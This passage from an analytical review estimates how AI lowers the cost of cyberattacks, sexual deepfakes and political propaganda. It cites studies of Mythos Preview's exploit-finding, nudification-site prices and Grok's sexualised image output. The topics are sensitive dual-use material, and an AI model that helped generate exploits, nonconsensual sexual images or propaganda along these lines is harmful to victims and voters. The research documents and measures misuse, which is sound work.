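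There is less evidence about new attackers. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way into a program, and had a working exploit by the next morning. This suggests that the years of study Schneier had in mind are no longer necessary for this step. But they were engineers at the company that built the model, and there is no count of failed requests. Someone with no technical background would probably struggle more, and would still have to choose a victim, use the exploit without being caught and make money from it.

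The model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defences that only make an attack tedious, rather than blocking it outright, to lose much of their value, because a model run at scale gets through tedious work quickly.

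### How widely the ability has spread

Some researchers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated how unusual its model was. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers at the company AISLE found one of the same flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD, with much cheaper models such as GPT-5.4-nano. They did not claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw. They also tested only whether models could reason about an exploit, and acknowledged that building one might take a model like Mythos Preview. Some people cited the study as proof that any cheap model would be enough, which the researchers had not claimed.

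Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reports another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If so, Mythos Preview was less special than it seemed, but that is hardly reassuring, because a second company had a model with much the same skills.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI since 2023, also found progress. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The second result is more relevant to crime, because a real break-in fails if any essential step fails. Anthropic has since released a successor, Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs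 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Anthropic can decide who uses its own models, but not who uses open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by somewhat less than a year. If the same is true in hacking, open models should reach the level of Mythos Preview by about early 2027. If prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year, a search like the one of OpenBSD would by then cost between about $1,500 and $4,000. The figures for the lag and the fall in prices describe AI in general, and the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter.

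### From test scores to harm

A test can show that a model exploits a certain flaw for a certain price, but not how many more break-ins will follow. Two groups have tried to estimate that number.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the steps that hold attackers back. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service. They split each type into stages, from researching the target to stealing the data, and found the bottlenecks using records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of each stage's relative cost. The framework's last step is to test how far AI reduces the cost of a bottleneck by measuring how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user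 needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.

Suppose a break-in takes 100 hours: 10 to research the target, 70 to build an exploit and 20 to get from the first machine to the valuable data. If AI does the research instantly, the attacker still needs 90 hours. If AI instead makes exploits ten times faster to build, the total falls to 37 hours. Most of the remaining time is then spent moving through the network, and building exploits instantly would save only another seven hours.

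Rodriguez and colleagues propose repeatedly pricing the same basket of attacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. In their test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges that had never been public, including 6 of the 10 easiest and 1 of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mostly let attackers work faster and at larger scale, without making new kinds of attack possible.

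That conclusion is about a model more than a year older than Mythos Preview. Speed and scale alone can also change the kind of harm. Another finding will probably hold for longer. Most tests of AI hacking concentrate on exploiting flaws, but models also showed promise at stages few researchers test, such as studying a target or avoiding detection. A high score on an exploit test may therefore be a poor guide to an attack whose bottleneck is at another stage.

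The second method puts a number on the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different cyberattacks for the organisation SaferAI. Each one multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $20,000 of damage, for a total of $2 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to just over $10 million. The harm would also rise fivefold if the number of attackers grew to 500 and nothing else changed. The first case could be mostly the same attackers doing better, while the second adds 400 new ones, so the separate factors are more informative than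 the total.

To estimate the factors, Murray and colleagues first set out the risk without AI. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and each had to supply 50 estimates for it. For the other eight attacks, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

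In the models, AI available in October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues think that part of this result came from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. All four factors contributed to the increases. Their importance varied by attack, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. In the ransomware models, the number of attackers targeting small businesses rose, but the number targeting large ones barely did.

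Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that an attack step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts also disagreed with each other most about these quantities. This is a problem because the number of attackers is central to the dispute about AI and crime. Criminals also publish almost nothing about their failures, so even the estimates of harm without AI are uncertain.

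The increases also assume that defences stay as they were. But the estimated harm is much higher once AI can do every task in the two sets of tests. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say that Mythos Preview has mostly outgrown the tests they used to rely on, so the October 2025 estimates may already be too low for attackers who can get a model that strong.

### Safety thresholds

Murray and colleagues criticise how AI companies usually handle these risks. A company tests a model for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if the model exceeds a set level. Because nobody estimates the harm itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

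These thresholds often depend on who gains the ability as well as on what the model can do. For biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used thresholds based on whether a model would significantly help people with only basic technical training. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish between AI letting more people launch sophisticated attacks and AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks. A threshold about novices could miss the second effect, for example if an established gang used AI to attack thousands of small firms it used to ignore.

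A test of ability alone could also miss a fall in price. Companies normally test what a new model can do, but an ability that is too expensive to be worth using at first may be 13 times cheaper a year later, perhaps from a different company. The models that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 could already find flaws in browser extensions and search a stranger's emails for secrets. A test of ability would have given the same result whether the search cost $270 or $20, but criminals might use it only at the lower price.

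## Market prices and surveys on sexual image forgery

Forged sexual images are sold in a market where sellers post prices and buyers describe whom they want to see undressed. Tests of hacking can estimate the price of an attack, but they can't show who would pay it. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of AI for forged sexual images as considerable, and some attackers don't need to make money from them. If falling prices have changed who does harm and to whom, the change should be easiest to see in this market.

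Most of these forgeries are now deepfakes, images or videos made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they never did.

### The fall in price

MrDeepFakes, a website where members shared sexual deepfake videos and commissioned new ones, was the best-known market until it closed in 2025. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public pages in late 2023, when it hosted about 43,000 videos. They found 830 requests that offered payment, and 58 posts that named a price. The average price was $87.50, and a moderator warned that nobody charging $10 to $50 could deliver good work. The highest price, $1,500, was for a film scene that another moderator thought AI could not produce. A special-effects professional would have needed at least two weeks to make it by hand, which gives some idea of what a convincing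 forgery cost before AI.

Members who wanted to make their own videos had to collect many pictures of the person's face, learn difficult software and find a powerful computer. Buyers had to tell a stranger whom they wanted to see and then wait for the video, which one satisfied customer received within a week.

"Nudification" websites do away with most of this. The user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and gets back a nude one, in some cases within 15 seconds. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 of these sites as they were in August 2024. The average price was 64 cents an image. The lowest was 6 cents, and some images were free to users who watched advertisements. Nine sites also offered to place the person in sexual positions or videos. None checked whether the person in the photograph had consented, and four let customers buy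 and generate images without logging in.

Gibson and colleagues compare their 64 cents with the $87.50 on MrDeepFakes, a 137-fold difference, but the first is the price of a still image and the second is the price of a custom video. According to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), reported prices in South Korea were as low as 2,000 won for an image and 13,000 won for a video, or roughly $1.50 and $10. The drop in video prices from $87.50 to $10 is only about ninefold, which would narrowly fail Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test for surveillance.

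The fall in price matters less than the fall in the number of photographs needed. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, point out that a few years ago, fitting an image generator to one person took at least 20 clear photographs. This protected ordinary people and made celebrities the easiest targets, because the internet is full of pictures of them. Current tools can work from a single photograph, so anyone with a profile picture is now a possible target.

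### Celebrities, classmates and colleagues

The people on MrDeepFakes were mostly hobbyists and their customers. About 1,880 members had uploaded videos, and 707 had offered to pay for one, nearly all of them only once. Han and colleagues closely read 263 of the paid requests. In about a quarter, the buyer openly linked the request to his own sexual pleasure. Some buyers wanted to humiliate the woman, and 7% presented their request as a service to other members.

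Most of their targets were famous, as the site's rules required. The rules set thresholds such as 100,000 followers on Instagram, though 14% of the 1,942 people who appeared most often fell far short. Of those 1,942 people, 95.3% were women, and most of them were actors or musicians. Two members who specialised in Latin American women had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders. In eight of the requests, the buyer said outright that the target was not a celebrity, and two were for women the buyer knew personally.

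Cui and colleagues found very different targets on 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board where people ask others for sexual material. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos there. Non-celebrities accounted for 55.8%, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 86.1% of a separate sample of 1,000 threads from the same board began with a request for a fake. Requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

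Cui and colleagues describe the move from 4.7% to 55.8% as a shift, but the two figures come from different sites. MrDeepFakes banned requests for private people and 4chan doesn't, so some of the difference would have existed even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The 4chan board also took requests for Photoshop fakes before it took requests for AI ones. Many people on the board only upload a photograph and ask for a fake, which a small group of skilled members makes for free. The most prolific of these members had made 780.

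Schools provide better evidence of new attackers. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that in 2023 girls in at least nine countries started to learn that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes. Mantzarlis attributes this to general-purpose AI models, which needed only one photo and no technical skill. In South Korea, one teacher found sexual deepfakes of herself on a student's phone. A Telegram chat room there had more than 220,000 members and a bot that turned a woman's photograph into a sexual image in five to seven seconds. Few of these students could have made such a picture with the face-swapping software of 2020, and they would have had trouble commissioning one from a site that accepted only celebrities as subjects.

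The share of victims who are women has hardly changed. Women made up 95.3% of the main targets on MrDeepFakes and 96% of the targets in a detailed analysis of over 2,000 downloadable deepfake models in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Cheaper forgery seems to have put a wider range of women at risk.

### What young people report

Several organisations have surveyed young people. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, asked about AI in its 2023 survey of minors, then ran a separate study, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* reports on household surveys of about 1,000 children who use the internet in each of 11 countries. Common Sense Media (2026) cites a survey of American high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis,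 cites a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain.

| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2023 | 1,040 aged 9–17 | Knowing of peers who had used AI to make nudes of other children | 11% |
| Thorn, 2025 | 1,200 aged 13–20 | Knowing a victim of a deepfake nude | 13% |
| Thorn, 2025 | The same 1,200 | Being a victim | 6% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | High school students | Hearing of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school | 12% |
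| UNICEF | About 11,000 aged 12–17 | Being a victim in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |
| Save the Children | Young people in Spain | Being a victim before turning 18 | 20% |

The figures for victims range from 4% or less to 20%, partly because the surveys cover different periods and age groups. UNICEF's figures are probably the most reliable, because it chose households to represent each country. But 4% of 1,000 children is only 40, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 5% because of sampling error alone. UNICEF USA puts the total across the countries surveyed at 1.2 million victims or more in a year. Some victims will also have answered no because they have never seen the picture.

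In Thorn's 2025 study, the share of young people who said they were victims is hard to reconcile with the share who said they knew one. If 6% of young people were victims, scattered at random, and each young person knew only five others well enough to hear about it, about 27% would know a victim, twice as many as said they did. Victims may tell hardly anyone, and Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that fear and shame stop young people from seeking help. Cases may also cluster in a few schools, or some people may have answered yes carelessly, which can badly distort a survey when the true share is only a few percent.

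Thorn recruits from opt-in online panels, and in the latest survey, children could take part only through their parents. Thorn acknowledges that stigma may lead to under-reporting, and that children who come from restrictive homes or have suffered the worst harm may be less likely to take part.

### Old abuse and new awareness

Sexual abuse through images didn't start with AI. Almost one in four of the 13- to 17-year-olds in a Thorn survey said someone had sent or shown them a real nude picture of a peer without the peer's knowledge, according to the news outlet SAN. A boy who would once have passed round a real photograph may now forge one instead, which would increase the number of deepfakes but not the number of boys doing harm.

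Even if this explanation is right, there are still new victims. A real nude can hurt only someone who has taken one or been secretly filmed. A girl who had never taken such a picture was fairly safe unless she knew a malicious person who was good at Photoshop.

The surveys may also be measuring awareness, which is harder to rule out. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), only 31% of teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes". As more of them learn it, more will recognise something that happened to a friend. One forged picture in a school of 1,000 pupils can also lead hundreds of them to say they know someone who was targeted. The figures of 11% in 2023 and 13% in 2025 don't show a trend, because Thorn asked an older group a different question in 2025.

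Counts from child-protection hotlines have similar problems. Reports can increase because a company has started scanning more of its service, and one user can produce thousands of images, so a hotline's total is a poor measure of the number of forgers. Hotlines can still confirm that a tool produces illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

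To separate the explanations, a survey would have to ask the same questions about real and forged nudes every year. If young people are simply more willing to report abuse, reports of both should rise, whereas cheaper forgery should mainly raise reports of forged nudes. Thorn is well placed to do this because it has recruited in much the same way since 2019 and added questions on deepfake nudes in 2025. Archived 4chan threads would also help, because they could show what share of the Photoshop requests were for images of private people. The most direct evidence on new attackers would come from police files and the customer records of nudification sites, which could show how old the users are and whether they had done anything similar before.

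### Grok in January 2026

A new feature on Elon Musk's social network X came close to being an experiment on what happens when forgery becomes free and effortless. According to The Independent, on 29 December 2025 X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, which owns X. Users could ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result publicly.

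On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for *The New York Times*. Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

- The *Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. It put the share at 41% or more, or 1.8 million images of women.
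- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 65% as sexualised, or about three million in total, including men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall.
- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for the nonprofit AI Forensics. In 53% of them, somebody was wearing very little, and 2% showed a person who looked 18 or younger to an AI model.

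The estimates differ mostly because their definitions differ. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its three million includes many that are much milder than those from a nudification site. None of these methods can show whether the people pictured consented, and some users were presumably altering photographs of themselves. The figure for children is based on 101 images, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. But even the lowest estimate is far larger than the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes had built up over several years.

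Forgery was already cheap, with nudification sites charging as little as 6 cents. Grok removed the need to look for such a site, and perhaps also the embarrassment, since thousands of others were doing the same thing in public. So small obstacles may have been holding many people back. But Musk's post was also an advertisement, and nobody has published a count of the people who made the requests, so it isn't clear how many were new to this kind of abuse. Some victims were influencers, musicians or actresses, but others seemed to be ordinary X users.

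X then put some of the obstacles back. On 8 or 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. This is one of the few cases where researchers could observe the effect of a price increase. Some people may have stopped because of the loss of anonymity rather than the price, since paying gives the company their card details. On 14 January, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok's account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and its separate app and website kept generating sexual content in private.

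Governments in several countries opened investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began one into X in January and by October was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article reports that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

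### Attempts to raise the price again

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), the act makes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI forgeries, a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a complaint. MrDeepFakes closed about a week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off.

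Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how the law and the closure affected the amount of fake pornography posted on 4chan and two other large sites, which they don't name. For each site, they found the weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography that had most closely followed the fakes section before April 2025. They used that mix to estimate how much fake pornography people would have posted without the law and the closure, and compared it with the fakes section up to the end of September.

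The 4chan board received about 3,300 more posts a week than the comparison predicted. On one of the unnamed sites, the fakes section gained about 740 posts and 110 newly active contributors a week. On the other, the section for AI-generated images gained about 100 posts and 11 contributors, while the sections for fakes and celebrities didn't change significantly.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity elsewhere. Their result is good evidence that the two events didn't suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. On the first unnamed site, posts began to rise in March, before the bill had passed the House, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. The comparison also uses ordinary pornography, which didn't benefit from better AI in the same way, so some of the extra posts may reflect improving tools. The researchers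 found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, so they measured the effect of a new law before anybody had enforced it there. US authorities did seize two deepfake sites under the Act in June 2026, but those sites showed famous women.

Refusing to process payments did a lot of damage to spammers, but it looks less promising against forgers. Nudification sites have accepted Visa, PayPal and cryptocurrency, and they can switch to cryptocurrency when card companies drop them. On 4chan, there is no payment to block. But refusing payments could work on casual users. A curious 15-year-old with a debit card, the kind of attacker cheap apps brought in, may well give up if he first has to buy cryptocurrency.

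Advertising and app stores also matter because casual users find the tools through them. Reporting by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, led to the removal of thousands of advertisements, and Meta sued a company behind several of the apps, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. Even so, Mantzarlis counted more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's services in 2025, and found that Apple and Google still carried apps for some of them. Ten leading sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. These counts can't show how much higher traffic would have been without the removals.

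Restricting the tools themselves runs into the problem Bengio and colleagues described for open-weight models. Most of the images and videos Cui and colleagues could trace came from such models. They also found that 4chan members shared nearly all of their sexually explicit models through a single archive site. Of the models there, 63% had been deleted at least once from the site that first published them, yet people could still download every one. Setting up these models takes some technical patience, but using websites like those Gibson and colleagues studied doesn't, so closing the websites would restore at least part of the skill barrier.

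## Counts of political forgeries and studies of propaganda

The tools that schoolboys use to make fake nudes of their classmates can also fake a politician's speech. Political forgeries became easier to make over the same years, and many people expected AI to produce a flood of them in the 2024 elections. By most counts that didn't happen, which is the best evidence the sceptics have. A fake nude can hurt its victim even if only one classroom sees it, but to affect an election, a fake speech has to reach many voters and change what some of them do.

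### The elections of 2024

Sayash Kapoor, who rated sexual forgery a considerable danger under his marginal-risk framework, was much less worried about political forgery. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, he and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, taken from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to read out messages he had typed. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used a politician's face, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

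Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive case would have cost without AI, if the forger had hired a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the videos turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

The most famous case was a recorded phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording for a political consultant said it took him 20 minutes and $1. PolitiFact adds that the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. If a voice impersonator would have charged a few hundred dollars, the price fell a few hundredfold, far more than the tenfold drop that Bankston and Soltani proposed as a test for surveillance. But a few hundred dollars was already trivial to anyone who could pay for a consultant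 and a mass phone call, so the lower price gave few new people a reason to try. The consultant also faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, penalties that AI did nothing to reduce.

Many forgers didn't use AI. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a catalogue of false claims about the US election in which such "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

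Seventy-eight cases is a surprisingly low number for a year of elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have gaps, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Lists of known cases probably miss forgeries in small local races, where a cost of a few hundred dollars is more likely to have deterred someone. Pricing forgeries one at a time also hides the effect of volume, since one fake at $300 is cheap but a thousand cost $300,000.

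### Supply and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the quiet year to limited demand for misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already believe and don't examine them closely, so a crude fake works on them about as well as a polished one. People on the other side will reject both. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had similarly argued in 2023 that producers could already meet the demand for misinformation and that the hard part was getting anyone to see it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also calls AI's influence on election outcomes overestimated.

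The two biggest false stories of the last weeks of the US campaign, about people eating pets and about federal relief after two hurricanes, fit this account. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI drove neither. Both spread because people wanted to repeat them, and neither needed a convincing picture.

Kapoor and Narayanan say the argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both parties already reach their voters. Where one side has few writers or speaks a language that few propagandists know, there may be unmet demand. The argument is also about changing votes, but a forger may only want to frighten or humiliate one candidate.

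### The 2026 midterms

Kapoor and Narayanan's figures describe the tools of 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 and 164 by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had found 220, with at least $137 million spent on them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). After the election, the total was reported as $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which would make the 2024 figure about $60,000 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

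The use of AI in politics has changed a great deal since the sceptics did their counting, but it is still a small part of the whole. Spending on all advertisements had passed $7 billion before the end of October, and the AI share was under 3%, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The group calls its count an underestimate, since 69% of the AI advertisements it found in September didn't disclose their use of AI, and coders can easily miss a small alteration.

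The advertisers were mostly the same people who have always paid for attack ads, but now they could show events that had never happened. About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party, according to Deck. *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that some ads put opponents beside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

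The ads don't seem to have worked very well. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans had heavy losses and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence about the ads, because Republicans may have lost for other reasons and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

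Showing the 220 ads on television and online cost $137 million, or about $620,000 each. AI can cut the cost of filming an attack ad to almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to show it.

These are openly paid advertisements. Covert forgeries are harder to count. According to Wang in *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Taiwan's National Security Bureau found over half a million posts in early 2025 that it tied to China and classed as AI-generated or manipulated. "Manipulated" presumably includes ordinary editing, and a count of posts doesn't show whether anybody read them.

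### The liar's dividend

Forgeries can do damage even when nobody believes them. Kapoor and Narayanan are otherwise sceptical, but they make an exception for the "liar's dividend", the advantage people in power gain when they can dismiss real evidence against them as fake.

A mayor who is recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is AI-generated. If guilty politicians deny such recordings as readily as innocent ones do, voters who think one recording in 100 is forged should find the denial very unlikely to be true, while voters who think half are forged should find it as likely to be true as not. The lie is therefore more useful when forgery is common, or when people believe it is. Each new fake helps everyone who is caught on tape, including people the forger has never heard of. Voters and whoever made the real recording become new victims, even if every forgery fails.

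In a poll by NPR, PBS and Marist, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content was likely to spread misleading information in the midterms, according to Gettysburg Connection. That fear could help liars even while the number of deceptive fakes stays low.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician. Claiming that the story was misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising. This claim worked when people had read about the scandal but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so politicians may now find it easier to dismiss real videos too.

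John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in two survey experiments that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake, and didn't help them spot deepfakes.

A British case from 2024 shows how this might happen outside a survey. A clip of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration was popular among right-wing users. It looked AI-generated because her mouth didn't match her words and the BBC logo seemed to move, but according to Verdict it was a real recording from a 2015 rally. Anyone who checked only for signs of AI would have called it a forgery and missed the actual deception, which was the date.

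### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Most propaganda is text, and one Russian operation left an unusually good record of how it used AI. DC Weekly was a website with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators used it to publish false stories about Ukraine as news. One story claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rest of the site was there to make it look real.

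Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September they began using one of OpenAI's models to rewrite articles instead. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, including one that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and US politicians.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 to compare its output before and after the switch. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as in its busier earlier months. The researchers used those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down just before the switch, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the gain.

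Articles also combined more topics after the switch. A topic model that sorted them into 28 topics gave an average diversity score of 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. The score measures the mix within a typical article, so a site could cover many subjects and still score close to zero if each article kept to one. The change in sources is more persuasive. Before the switch, the operators could copy only outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and have the language model add the slant.

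To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with the argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The researchers can't rule out that the operators hired more people or changed something else in the same week. They also had no data on visits, so 2.4 times as many articles doesn't mean 2.4 times as many readers. They describe one attacker working faster with the same aims, which is a change in degree. Copying articles was already almost free, but AI gave the operators text that a search engine couldn't trace to its source. After the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, several very similar ones appeared under the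 names of other American cities. Exposing a site now seems to do less harm to its owners.

### When AI drafting is cheaper

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when propagandists should let a model write social media posts and pay people only to check them. The model is cheaper if

(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so w ÷ L is the cost of a post written by hand. Checking a draft is α times as fast as writing a post. IC is the price of each draft from the model, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by p spreads the cost of the bad drafts over the good ones. Because IC is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1 ÷ p. If people check six times as fast as they write, using the model saves money once more than about one draft in six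 is usable.

Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. He had no direct figures for α, so he assumed it was between 2 and 10, based on studies of programmers. Averaged over these ranges, a human-written post cost 44 cents, and AI became cheaper once a quarter of its drafts were usable.

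Musser priced GPT-4, which cost $60 per million tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). By January 2026, OpenAI's similar but newer GPT-4.1 cost about $8, going by the figures in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). The table uses the midpoints of Musser's ranges ($5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, α of 6) and assumes 40-token posts and a model whose drafts are usable three times in four.

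| Method | Cost per usable post | Ten million usable posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 36 cents | $3.6 million |
| GPT-4 at the 2023 price, people check | 8.4 cents | $842,000 |
| GPT-4.1, people check | 8.1 cents | $815,000 |
| GPT-4.1, nobody checks | 0.04 cents | $4,300 |

The newer price is 7.5 times lower, but it makes a checked post only 3% cheaper. Even with a free model, a checked post would cost 8.1 cents, since almost all of the money pays the people who check. Removing the checkers cuts the cost by a factor of about 190, but 3.3 million bad posts go out along with the ten million good ones. Musser thinks a propagandist who wants to distract people rather than persuade them would find this acceptable.

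Language models mostly save a state money on propaganda it already produced. Musser estimated that by the end of 2021, operators linked to each of ten countries had posted about two million or more fake tweets. AI companies can't remove much of the saving by closing accounts, because the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model. If that model is 90% as reliable as the company's and both produce usable text more than half the time, even the best monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

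A small group gains more from the lower cost. Puri estimated that consumer hardware running a small open-weight model would have enough computing power to repeat a campaign around the Brexit referendum, in which about 13,000 automated accounts posted some 65,000 tweets in two weeks. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, could run any of the harmful campaigns he studied. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small write well enough. By the midpoints in the table, 65,000 tweets would cost about $24,000 if people wrote them and about $21 with GPT-4.1, an amount one person could afford.

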